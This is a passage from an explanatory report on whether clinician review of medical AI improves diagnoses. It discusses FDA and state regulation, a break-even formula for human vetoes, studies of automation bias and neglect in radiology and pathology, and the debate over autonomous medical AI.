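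The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions. It reasons that a clinician in a hurry probably won't have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under time pressure. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the test and remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not defined "time critical". A sepsis alert would probably count as time-critical.

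The FDA reads the statute as covering software that gives clinicians options, without a specific diagnosis or directive. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The clinician has no alternatives on the screen to compare with that recommendation, so catching an error depends more on what they already know. The guidance gives paired examples to show the limits of this leniency.

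| Type of software | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA continues to regulate it as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Heart risk score | Predicts future cardiovascular events from routine patient data | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Lung transplant risk score | Estimates the risk of death at 90 days and one year, for planning before surgery | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay, to guide immediate action |
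| Back pain advice | Recommends a care pathway for chronic pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute pain after an injury |
| Radiology report software | Summarizes the radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis from guidelines | Analyzes the image to produce the findings |

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA Commissioner Makary presented the revision of 6 January, which the current version replaced, as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency issued that revision without seeking public comment.

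Under the statute, software that meets all four conditions is not a device, so the FDA can't use device law to demand evidence about overrides. But after notice and a period for comment, the US health secretary can bring software back under device law by finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

For software still regulated as a medical device, the FDA can make a protocol part of the clearance, as it did with VisiRad XR's independent first reading. The clearance does not require hospitals to measure whether that order improves physicians' decisions.

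### State laws and the World Health Organization

Some American states regulate how clinicians and insurers use AI. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review all records created with it and tell patients about its use. This goes further than the FDA's test, because the practitioner must actually carry out the review. The law does not specify how many errors the review should catch. California's Senate Bill 1120, in effect since January 2025, requires health insurers to have a licensed professional, not an algorithm, make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary.

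The World Health Organization's guidance does not bind governments or hospitals. Under its principle of human autonomy, as Gitau describes it, AI systems should preserve clinicians' independent judgment and leave the final decision to people. Gitau supports the principle but warns that clinicians may lose some of the skill they need to make that decision well. If software takes over routine bone marrow counts, for example, pathologists may get less practice at recognizing unusual cells and so become worse at noticing the software's mistakes.

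Toro-Tobon's broader objection is that American, European and WHO policy, by relying on clinician review, shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Toro-Tobon adds that this policy assumes doctors who are already short of time and attention can reliably catch the errors of complex systems while caring for patients.

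## When a human veto improves the diagnosis

A veto can raise or lower diagnostic accuracy, because clinicians can reject a tool's right outputs as well as its wrong ones. The effect depends on how often the tool is wrong, how many of its errors clinicians correct, and how many of its right outputs they reject.

### The break-even rule

Let *e* be the tool's error rate and *f* the mistaken override rate (*m* in the earlier formula). Let *c* be the share of the tool's errors that clinicians replace with the right answer. This equals the catch rate for a yes-or-no question, but can be lower when there are more possible answers.

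Without the veto, accuracy is 1 − *e*. With it, the final decision is right if the tool was right and the clinician left its output alone, or if the tool was wrong and the clinician fixed it:

accuracy with the veto = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ec*.

Subtracting 1 − *e* gives the change in accuracy, *ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*. The veto therefore helps only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*,

which means that clinicians must fix more wrong outputs than they spoil right ones.

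Suppose a tool is wrong 10% of the time and clinicians mistakenly override 5% of its right outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 are right, and the clinicians change 45 of those to wrong ones. They improve accuracy only if they correct more than 45 of the 100 wrong outputs, so *c* must exceed 0.45. If they correct 40, accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

Now suppose a better tool is wrong only 2% of the time. The same clinicians wrongly override 49 of its 980 correct outputs, and there are only 20 errors to fix. Breaking even would take a *c* of 2.45, which is impossible. Even if the clinicians caught every error, they would lower accuracy from 98% to 95.1%. To break even, they would also have to cut their mistaken overrides to about 2% of correct outputs.

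Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive an equivalent condition for a tool that is more accurate than the clinician. If clinicians keep every answer they and the tool agree on, the veto helps when the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. A hospital can check this from a sample of its overrides if it can find out whether the clinician or the tool was right. It doesn't need to know how many of the tool's errors its clinicians accepted.

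### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Suppose clinicians using the better tool catch 16 of its 20 errors, which is excellent, but also override 5% of its correct outputs. Only 16 of their 65 overrides, or about 25%, are correct. A clinician's doubts about a good tool have a low predictive value because the tool's errors are rare, just as the tool's flags in the first section had a low predictive value because the disease was rare.

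Clinicians also get little practice at catching rare errors. Someone who reads 25 outputs a day from this tool meets one error every two days on average, and may never learn which output it was. Hospitals have the same difficulty. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, calculate that if a serious harm occurs in 1% of cases, a hospital has to establish the truth in about 1,000 cases to expect ten examples of it.

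### What the reviewer has to know

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example of a justified override. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula because they know something that it leaves out. In medicine, the missing information could be an old scan, something the patient said or the feel of a lump. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites Rastogi and colleagues, who likewise argue that the designers of any human-AI team should identify the concrete source of the expected gain, such as access to different information.

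Clinicians can correct most of a tool's errors and still lower accuracy, as a hypothetical audit by Amoei and colleagues illustrates. Clinicians and a language model diagnose the same 1,000 cases separately. Only the clinicians are wrong in 80 cases, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If the clinicians always followed their own judgment, they would fix 60 of the model's 75 errors, a *c* of 80%, but they would also replace 80 of its correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Accuracy would fall from the model's 92.5% to 90.5%.

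In 140 cases, either the clinicians or the model is wrong, but not both. To improve on the model, the clinicians have to tell which of these errors are their own. Always choosing the correct answer in these cases would give an accuracy of 98.5%, because both are wrong in the remaining 15. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 7 cases, so some cases are probably hard for both. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammography study that found that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI.

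A veto is more likely to help if it is limited to outputs the tool is unsure about. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports such a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher, in which the AI reads the cases where it is confident and clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure themselves. The break-even rule shows why limiting review could work. Suppose the tool with a 10% error rate is confident about 800 of its 1,000 outputs, 16 of them wrong, and unsure about 200, 84 of them wrong. With *c* at 40% and *f* at 5%, clinicians who review only the 200 unsure outputs fix about 34 errors and change about 6 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 92.8%, compared with 89.5% when they review everything. The gain disappears if too many of the tool's errors are in outputs it is confident about.

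### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary scan. If a miss is *w* times as bad as a false alarm, the veto helps when

*w* × (misses corrected − misses caused) + (false alarms removed − false alarms caused) > 0.

In the first section's invented group of 1,000 patients, the tool misses 5 of the 50 sick people and raises 95 false alarms. If clinicians review only the people it flags, they dismiss 48 false alarms but also 5 correct ones. If they instead review only the people it clears, they find 3 of the 5 missed patients but also call back 30 healthy people.

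| | Tool alone | Clinicians review flags | Clinicians review all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed disease | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 95 | 47 | 125 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 94.3% | 87.3% |
| Total harm if *w* = 20 | 195 | 247 | 165 |

Reviewing flags makes diagnoses more accurate but leaves patients worse off, because it doubles the number of sick people who go home untreated. Reviewing all-clears makes diagnoses less accurate but leaves patients better off. Whether either review is worthwhile depends on *w*, which is how many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm. Reviewing flags is worthwhile only if *w* is less than 9.6, and reviewing all-clears only if *w* is more than 10.

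A hospital could therefore make it easier to override the tool in one direction than the other. EDITH's automatic arbitration of very high-scoring mammograms has this effect.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues publish counts from seven studies in which clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the tool's answer and then made a final decision. The counts are enough to calculate *c* and *f* for each study. The last column gives the value of *c* at which the veto would have broken even.

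| Task | Clinicians alone | Tool alone | Final decision | *f* | *c* | *c* needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 20% | 66% | 81% |
| Heart tracings | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 17% | 29% | 40% |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 16% | 49% | 82% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 10% | 39% | 42% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 10% | 63% | 41% |
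| Colorectal lesions | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 5% | 42% | 15% |
| Spinal X-ray | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 11% | 86% | 39% |

Clinicians were more accurate with the tool than without it in all seven studies. Their veto lowered the tool's accuracy in the first four, where the tool alone outperformed the clinicians alone, and raised it in the other three, where the clinicians were better.

In the first pattern, which Campagner and colleagues call a "dominance trap," clinicians lost accuracy mainly through automation neglect, meaning they kept their own wrong answers when the tool was right. Radiologists in the knee MRI study did this 238 times, and gave up a right answer for the tool's wrong one only 21 times. The imbalance runs the same way in the other three studies where the veto lowered accuracy. These counts fit automation neglect better than Campagner and colleagues' suggestion that a strong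 tool discourages clinicians from correcting it.

Five of the seven studies used a simulated tool, so researchers determined which cases it got wrong. The veto raised accuracy in both studies of real tools, one for colorectal lesions and one for spinal X-rays, but in only one of the five simulations. All seven tools were wrong in at least 16% of cases, and a tool with fewer errors would have been harder to improve on.

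### What the pooled experiments found

The largest test of the same pattern is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, which gave them a veto.

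They report Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
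| The same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

One of the pooled papers used an AI that was 73% accurate on two different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. On average, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

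Some of the tasks, such as those involving hotel reviews and birds, were very different from clinical work. The participants included students and online workers as well as doctors, and Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that at least 20 of the 106 experiments were medical. Results also varied enormously between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favor studies in which AI helps people, so the +0.64 may be too high. They also warn that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they prevent rare, very serious errors.

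A 2025 review by Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. According to Medical Economics, the teams did no better than AI alone, or than the better of clinician and AI working separately. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, and that showing its output alongside the case worked better than passing the case from one to the other. This is some evidence that an independent first reading does not always give the best final decision.

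*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 clinical studies published between 2015 and October 2025 and found that they usually measured short-term performance on a task, while few measured outcomes for patients or health systems. Most studies reported benefits from teamwork, but a study can show that a team outperforms clinicians alone without testing whether it also outperforms the tool alone.

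*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant baseline is physicians working alone, since regulators require human oversight anyway. That is the right baseline for a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool. But a regulator deciding whether to require oversight needs to know whether the tool does better with a physician than without one.

According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), combining independent human and AI judgments with a statistical formula reliably beats either alone. With a veto, the clinician has to combine the two judgments, usually without a record of how often the clinician and the AI are each right in similar cases.

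### The argument for removing physician review

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues take these findings further in an August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that language models already match or outperform physicians at five tasks: gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guideline and managing chronic disease. When AI alone is consistently better, they argue, a physician who checks its work is likely to make it worse. They expect the gap to widen as models improve and physicians lose skill, and predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical work by 2030.

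The evidence includes the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and studies of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, this aversion appeared in about 75% of studies on the topic and was strongest among experts. In the terms of the break-even rule, *e* is falling while *f* stays high. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports one of the essay's examples, in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on diagnostic reasoning, against 76% for physicians using it. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so the essay's premise about accuracy is easier to accept now than at the time of that study.

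The essay's conclusion still doesn't follow from accuracy alone. In Amoei and colleagues' hypothetical audit, the model was more accurate than the clinicians, yet a veto used on the right cases could have removed most of its errors. The conclusion also depends on the claim that physicians can't pick those cases well enough, which the essay bases on experiments in which few physicians had feedback or training on the tool's particular mistakes.

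The essay also leaves out radiology, the largest group of tools. epocrates notes that the essay makes this exception because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians in radiology, which accounted for more than three quarters of recent FDA authorizations. Two of the essay's four authors have a financial stake in autonomous care. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a partner at a firm that invests in health care. Those interests are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

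### Replies about accuracy

Some objections concern patients unlike the test cases. Medical Economics reports that in a few studies since 2024 physicians still matched or beat AI, including on cases with atypical features. If the tool errs more on unusual patients and the clinician can see what is unusual, a veto could help those patients even while it lowers average accuracy. Amoei and colleagues caution that the clinician and the tool may both get such cases wrong.

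In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter accepts that AI often outperforms doctors once someone has assembled the facts, but he had doubted that it could get those facts from patients. He cited an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when laypeople described the case. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that those laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms, and they point to 461 real visits in which an AI interviewed the patient by online chat. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that 77.1% of the AI's treatment recommendations were optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians'. Emanuel and Baker-Butler stress that the physicians had access to the AI's advice, but the physicians may not have read it. Wachter now expects AI to learn to assemble the facts of a messy case, so this objection may not last.

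In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji objects that most of the evidence measures steps in care, such as choosing a test, and that decades of quality improvement have shown that better steps don't always make patients healthier. In a trial in Kenyan clinics, for instance, documentation improved but the main clinical outcome did not. The objection applies equally to evidence in favor of the veto.

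A human veto might also protect against drift, a change in the tool or its inputs that makes it less accurate over time. Suppose clinicians correct 40% of the tool's errors (*c*) and wrongly override 5% of its correct outputs (*f*). Reviewing every output then adds a net 41 errors per 1,000 when the tool is wrong 2% of the time, and removes a net 40 per 1,000 if its error rate jumps to 20%. Reviewing everything would break even only if the tool spent about half its time at the higher error rate. Clinicians might catch a larger share of errors once they became frequent and obvious, but a hospital could also detect the jump by checking a random sample of outputs, then switch the tool off for everyone.

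Amoei and colleagues describe a less visible kind of drift, in which a model becomes more accurate overall but its remaining errors increasingly fall on cases that clinicians also get wrong. They suggest repeating the paired audit on cases from practice, but small audits provide little information about shared errors. Under the strict limit they propose, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

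A widely sold tool can also repeat the same fault in every hospital that uses it, whereas a physician's bad habit mostly affects that physician's patients. A second AI may not catch the fault. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases that found models' errors overlapped more with other models' errors than with physicians'. This supports keeping independent human judgment somewhere in the system, but not necessarily having a person review every output.

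### Accountability, consent and the BMJ critique

Other replies would hold even if AI made no diagnostic errors. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes an article by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, who argue that a person must weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the result. For example, a tool may correctly identify a thyroid nodule as suspicious in a frail 90-year-old who has good reasons to decline the biopsy. A physician who agrees to wait overrides the tool's recommendation without disputing its diagnosis. An audit that scored only diagnoses could count that override as a mistake.

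Patients may prefer a physician's decision even if it is slightly less accurate, and Wachter expects many to keep valuing what physicians offer besides diagnosis. But they can only make that choice if they know what the physician's review achieves. Patients told that "a doctor checks every result" will probably assume that the check catches errors, and a hospital that has never measured *c* can't tell them whether it does.

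Toro-Tobon and colleagues, writing in the BMJ, also doubt that physician review can serve as a failsafe. They describe the clinician in the loop as an idea borrowed from engineering that lets AI reach patients faster while promising safety, and under which physicians must also fit each output to a patient's culture and values. Emanuel and colleagues, in JAMA, would respond to unreliable review by removing the physician from some tasks. The BMJ critique instead implies that developers should have to make the tool safe without relying on physicians to correct its errors.

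## Experiments that test whether clinicians reject wrong advice

Experiments that give clinicians AI outputs known to be wrong can test directly whether clinicians catch and reject the errors. The most informative ones also record the clinicians' answers without the tool, which show whether the tool misled them or they would have made the same mistake anyway.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

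Radiologists sum up a mammogram with a BI-RADS category. On this standard scale, 1 means nothing to report, 2 means a benign finding, and 3 means a probably benign finding that usually calls for an early repeat scan. Categories 4 and 5 mean increasing suspicion of cancer and usually lead to a biopsy. An error of one or two categories can change whether the patient has an early repeat scan, a biopsy, or neither.

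In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists categorize 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system but were chosen by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
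|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. That group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

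To apply the break-even rule, suppose the accuracy rates in the middle column hold for the 28 correct suggestions in the main set. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists would have scored about 62%, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Only the very experienced group would have done better than accepting every suggestion, and only slightly, even though 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The radiologists also departed from about one in five correct suggestions, perhaps partly because neighboring BI-RADS categories are hard to tell apart.

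The study has no unaided readings, so it can't separate how much of the drop from about 80% to 20% reflects harm from wrong suggestions and how much reflects help from right ones. If the inexperienced group would have scored 50% alone, for instance, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 30 points and right ones raised it by 30.

### Cancers that the tool missed

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast-screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with marks from Lunit's commercial AI tool on the images, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the tool got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. In the remaining 32, it correctly marked 26 cancers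 and cleared 6 normal mammograms.

On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. For a typical reader, that means finding five or six of these cancers instead of ten.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 21% of those 14 normal mammograms when working alone and 39% with the tool. They therefore caught 39% of each kind of error with the tool, but it had made them worse at finding the missed cancers and better at clearing the healthy women. This difference shows up only when the catch rates are compared with how readers did alone.

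AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a case in which false alarms may have helped readers. The tool placed three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the tool, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured the others.

The eye-tracking data may partly explain the missed cancers. Readers' eyes paused 0.44 times per second on these cases with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to fully explain why detection nearly halved. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it, perhaps because the tool had not marked it.

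All the readers worked without AI first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of seeing the cases a second time. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists other limits, including the use of a single vendor's software and the readers' limited experience with AI. More experience might teach readers where the tool fails, but it might also make them complacent. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an accompanying editorial, warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good tool might overlook a change in its performance after a software update.

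Other studies of mammography have found that AI helps. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* cites a July 2026 study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

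These results are compatible with the eye-tracking study, because a tool can help on average while doing harm in the cases it gets wrong. In a hypothetical screening program with 600 cancers among 100,000 women, suppose the tool misses 60 of the cancers. If readers' detection of those 60 fell from 71% to 39%, they would miss about 19 more cancers. The tool would offset this loss if it helped them find 19 more of the other 540, an improvement of less than 4 percentage points.

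### Planted errors in a language model's advice

A language model can give a wrong diagnosis and justify it fluently. Qazi and colleagues tested whether such errors mislead doctors who have been taught to expect them. They released the trial as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, before publishing it in the medical journal NEJM AI in 2026.

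The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional sources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

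Three physicians then graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. They graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

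These averages understate the effect of each error, because half of the second group's cases contained no error. The 22 doctors in that group diagnosed 132 cases and got about 19 more wrong than they would have at the first group's rate. If all 19 were among the 66 cases with planted errors, there were about 29 fewer correct diagnoses for every 100 errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The errors couldn't have misled the others, so the effect on those who did consult it was probably larger.

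Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. It also doesn't show that the training was useless. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, and that untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Doctors may be as vulnerable to bad advice from a colleague as to bad advice from an AI. Springer Nature Communities' *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which radiologists and other hospital physicians received diagnostic advice on chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they attributed it to an AI or to a human radiologist. Wrong advice misled both groups regardless of the source they were given, and it misled the non-radiologists more. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to defer to advice that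 is hard to check.

### Systematically biased models

An earlier trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in December 2023, studied models whose errors follow a pattern, such as predicting one disease too often in a certain kind of patient. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomized 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

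AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI and 75.9% with a standard model's predictions, but only 61.7% with a biased model's. Adding explanations to the biased predictions raised accuracy to 63.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Standard predictions raised clinicians' scores by about 3 points, while biased ones lowered them by about 11. If a tool produced a mix of the two, clinicians would do better without it once more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased.

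Two thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and the survey ended in January 2023, when few clinicians had used such tools. The survey is good evidence that clinicians can miss systematic AI errors, but weaker evidence of how often they would miss them today.

### Milder results in pathology

Two recent studies of pathologists found much less harm, and both used errors that a real model had made. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of cells in an image that were tumor cells. This estimate matters because genetic tests need enough tumor DNA to work. The experts judged 20 images alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum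 for one common kind of DNA sequencing.

In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side of the threshold after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong alone switched to the right side after seeing a correct AI estimate. By this count, the AI made the decisions that follow from the estimates slightly worse, although it brought the estimates themselves closer to the true percentages on average.

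The experts could make these mistakes by moving only partway toward the AI's answer. In a statistical model of their final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Suppose an expert correctly puts the tumor cells at 30%, and the AI says 10%. Leaving aside the model's constant term, the final estimate would be 0.55 × 30 + 0.44 × 10, or about 21%, which is on the wrong side of the threshold.

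Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. Harmful switches occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without it. But the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. The countdown also increased the weight experts gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

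The second study, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found even less harm. In its trial, eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart, producing 5,264 pairs of readings. Accuracy rose from 83.2% without AI to 91.7% with it, and all eight pathologists improved.

The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of the assisted readings (15 cases, each read by all eight pathologists). The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of these readings and was correct in 26. But in 81 of the 93 matches, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

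### Harm per reading and harm per error

Those 12 harmful changes are 0.2% of all assisted readings, but 10% of the readings in which the AI was wrong. The first figure tells a hospital how much harm to expect from this particular tool. The second says more about how well pathologists resist its errors. The two are related by

harm per reading = share of outputs that are wrong × harm per wrong output.

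| Experiment | Share of outputs wrong | Correct answers lost per 100 wrong outputs | Correct answers lost per 100 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool missed (Taib and colleagues) | 23% | 32 | 7 |
| Written cases with planted errors (Qazi and colleagues) | 50% | 29 | 14 |
| Tumor cell estimates (Rosbach and colleagues) | at most about 50% | 14 or more | 7 |
| Lung pathology (Guo and colleagues) | 2.3% | 10 | 0.2 |

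The figures are only roughly comparable. The first two rows show the net loss of correct answers, while the pathology rows show every change from right to wrong. The first row leaves out the tool's false alarms, which did no net harm. The share of wrong outputs in the third row is an estimate based on the researchers' remark that the AI detected cells very accurately in about half of the images.

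Even so, the lung trial looks reassuring mostly because its AI was seldom wrong. In the table, its harm per reading is more than 60 times lower than in the trial with planted ChatGPT errors, but its harm per wrong output is only about three times lower.

The pathologists had few correct answers to lose, so the remaining difference may not mean that they were more vigilant. Of the 120 readings where the AI was wrong, they got at most 39 right when working alone. They lost 12 of those with the AI, or at least 31%. In the mammography study, readers' sensitivity fell 32 percentage points from 71%, a loss of 45% of the cancers they would have found alone. These estimates rest on few cases, so the two groups may have been about equally easy to mislead.

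### How clinicians can trust a tool too little and still follow its errors

The lung trial also provides strong evidence of automation neglect. The AI's predictions were right in 97.7% of readings, but the pathologists who saw them were right in only 91.7%. By these figures, the pathologists must have given a wrong diagnosis about 340 times when the AI had shown them the right one. They corrected the AI's errors only 26 times. Their final diagnoses were therefore 6 percentage points less accurate than the AI's predictions, though still much more accurate than those pathologists made without the tool. The trial may overstate the AI's accuracy because it took place at a single hospital that had also supplied data for developing the tool.

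Agarwal and colleagues found the same tendency in an experiment with 227 radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease. According to the summary in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the AI did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because they gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* also found automation neglect in its own experiment, where participants held on to their first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

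This seems to contradict the mammography experiments, but a radiologist can show both biases without changing habits. One way to see this is to write the radiologist's belief as odds:

final odds = own odds × (strength of the AI's evidence)^*w*.

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is if the patient has the disease than if not. The exponent *w* is the weight the radiologist gives that evidence. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the correct weight is 1.

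Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives an output that is 16 times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. A radiologist who gives this output full weight multiplies the odds by 16 and gets 4 to 1, or 80%. One who gives it half weight multiplies the odds by the square root of 16, which is 4, and gets even odds, or 50%.

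That radiologist neglects the AI. But if the patient is healthy and the radiologist treats anyone whose chance of pneumonia is above 40%, the AI's output has still changed a correct decision into a wrong one. An experiment that looks only at wrong outputs would record this as automation bias, while one that compares the weight the radiologist gives the AI with the AI's overall accuracy would record the same behavior as neglect.

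The second mistake, treating the AI as independent, adds to the problem. Suppose the radiologist and the AI both mistake a rib's shadow for a tumor, and the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 80%. Their agreement adds almost no information, so the probability should stay near 80%. If the radiologist counts the AI's output as separate evidence, even at half weight, the probability rises to 94%. The radiologist learns too little from the AI when the two disagree for good reasons, and becomes too confident when they share an error.

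The balance between the two biases probably also depends on who is using the tool. Less experienced readers followed wrong advice more often in the mammography and chest X-ray experiments. In the lung trial, AI raised junior pathologists' accuracy by 12.5 points and senior pathologists' by only 4.4. The juniors had more room to improve, but being ready to follow advice also helps when the advice is nearly always right. If a hospital urged all its clinicians to be more skeptical, it might protect juniors from the tool's rare errors but lead seniors to neglect its advice even more.

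### What the test conditions do to the estimates

Errors were much more common in most of these experiments than they would be in a tool worth buying. This exaggerates the harm per reading, but its effect on the harm per error is less clear, because participants who keep seeing errors may grow suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. Sánchez concludes that the two mammography experiments show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

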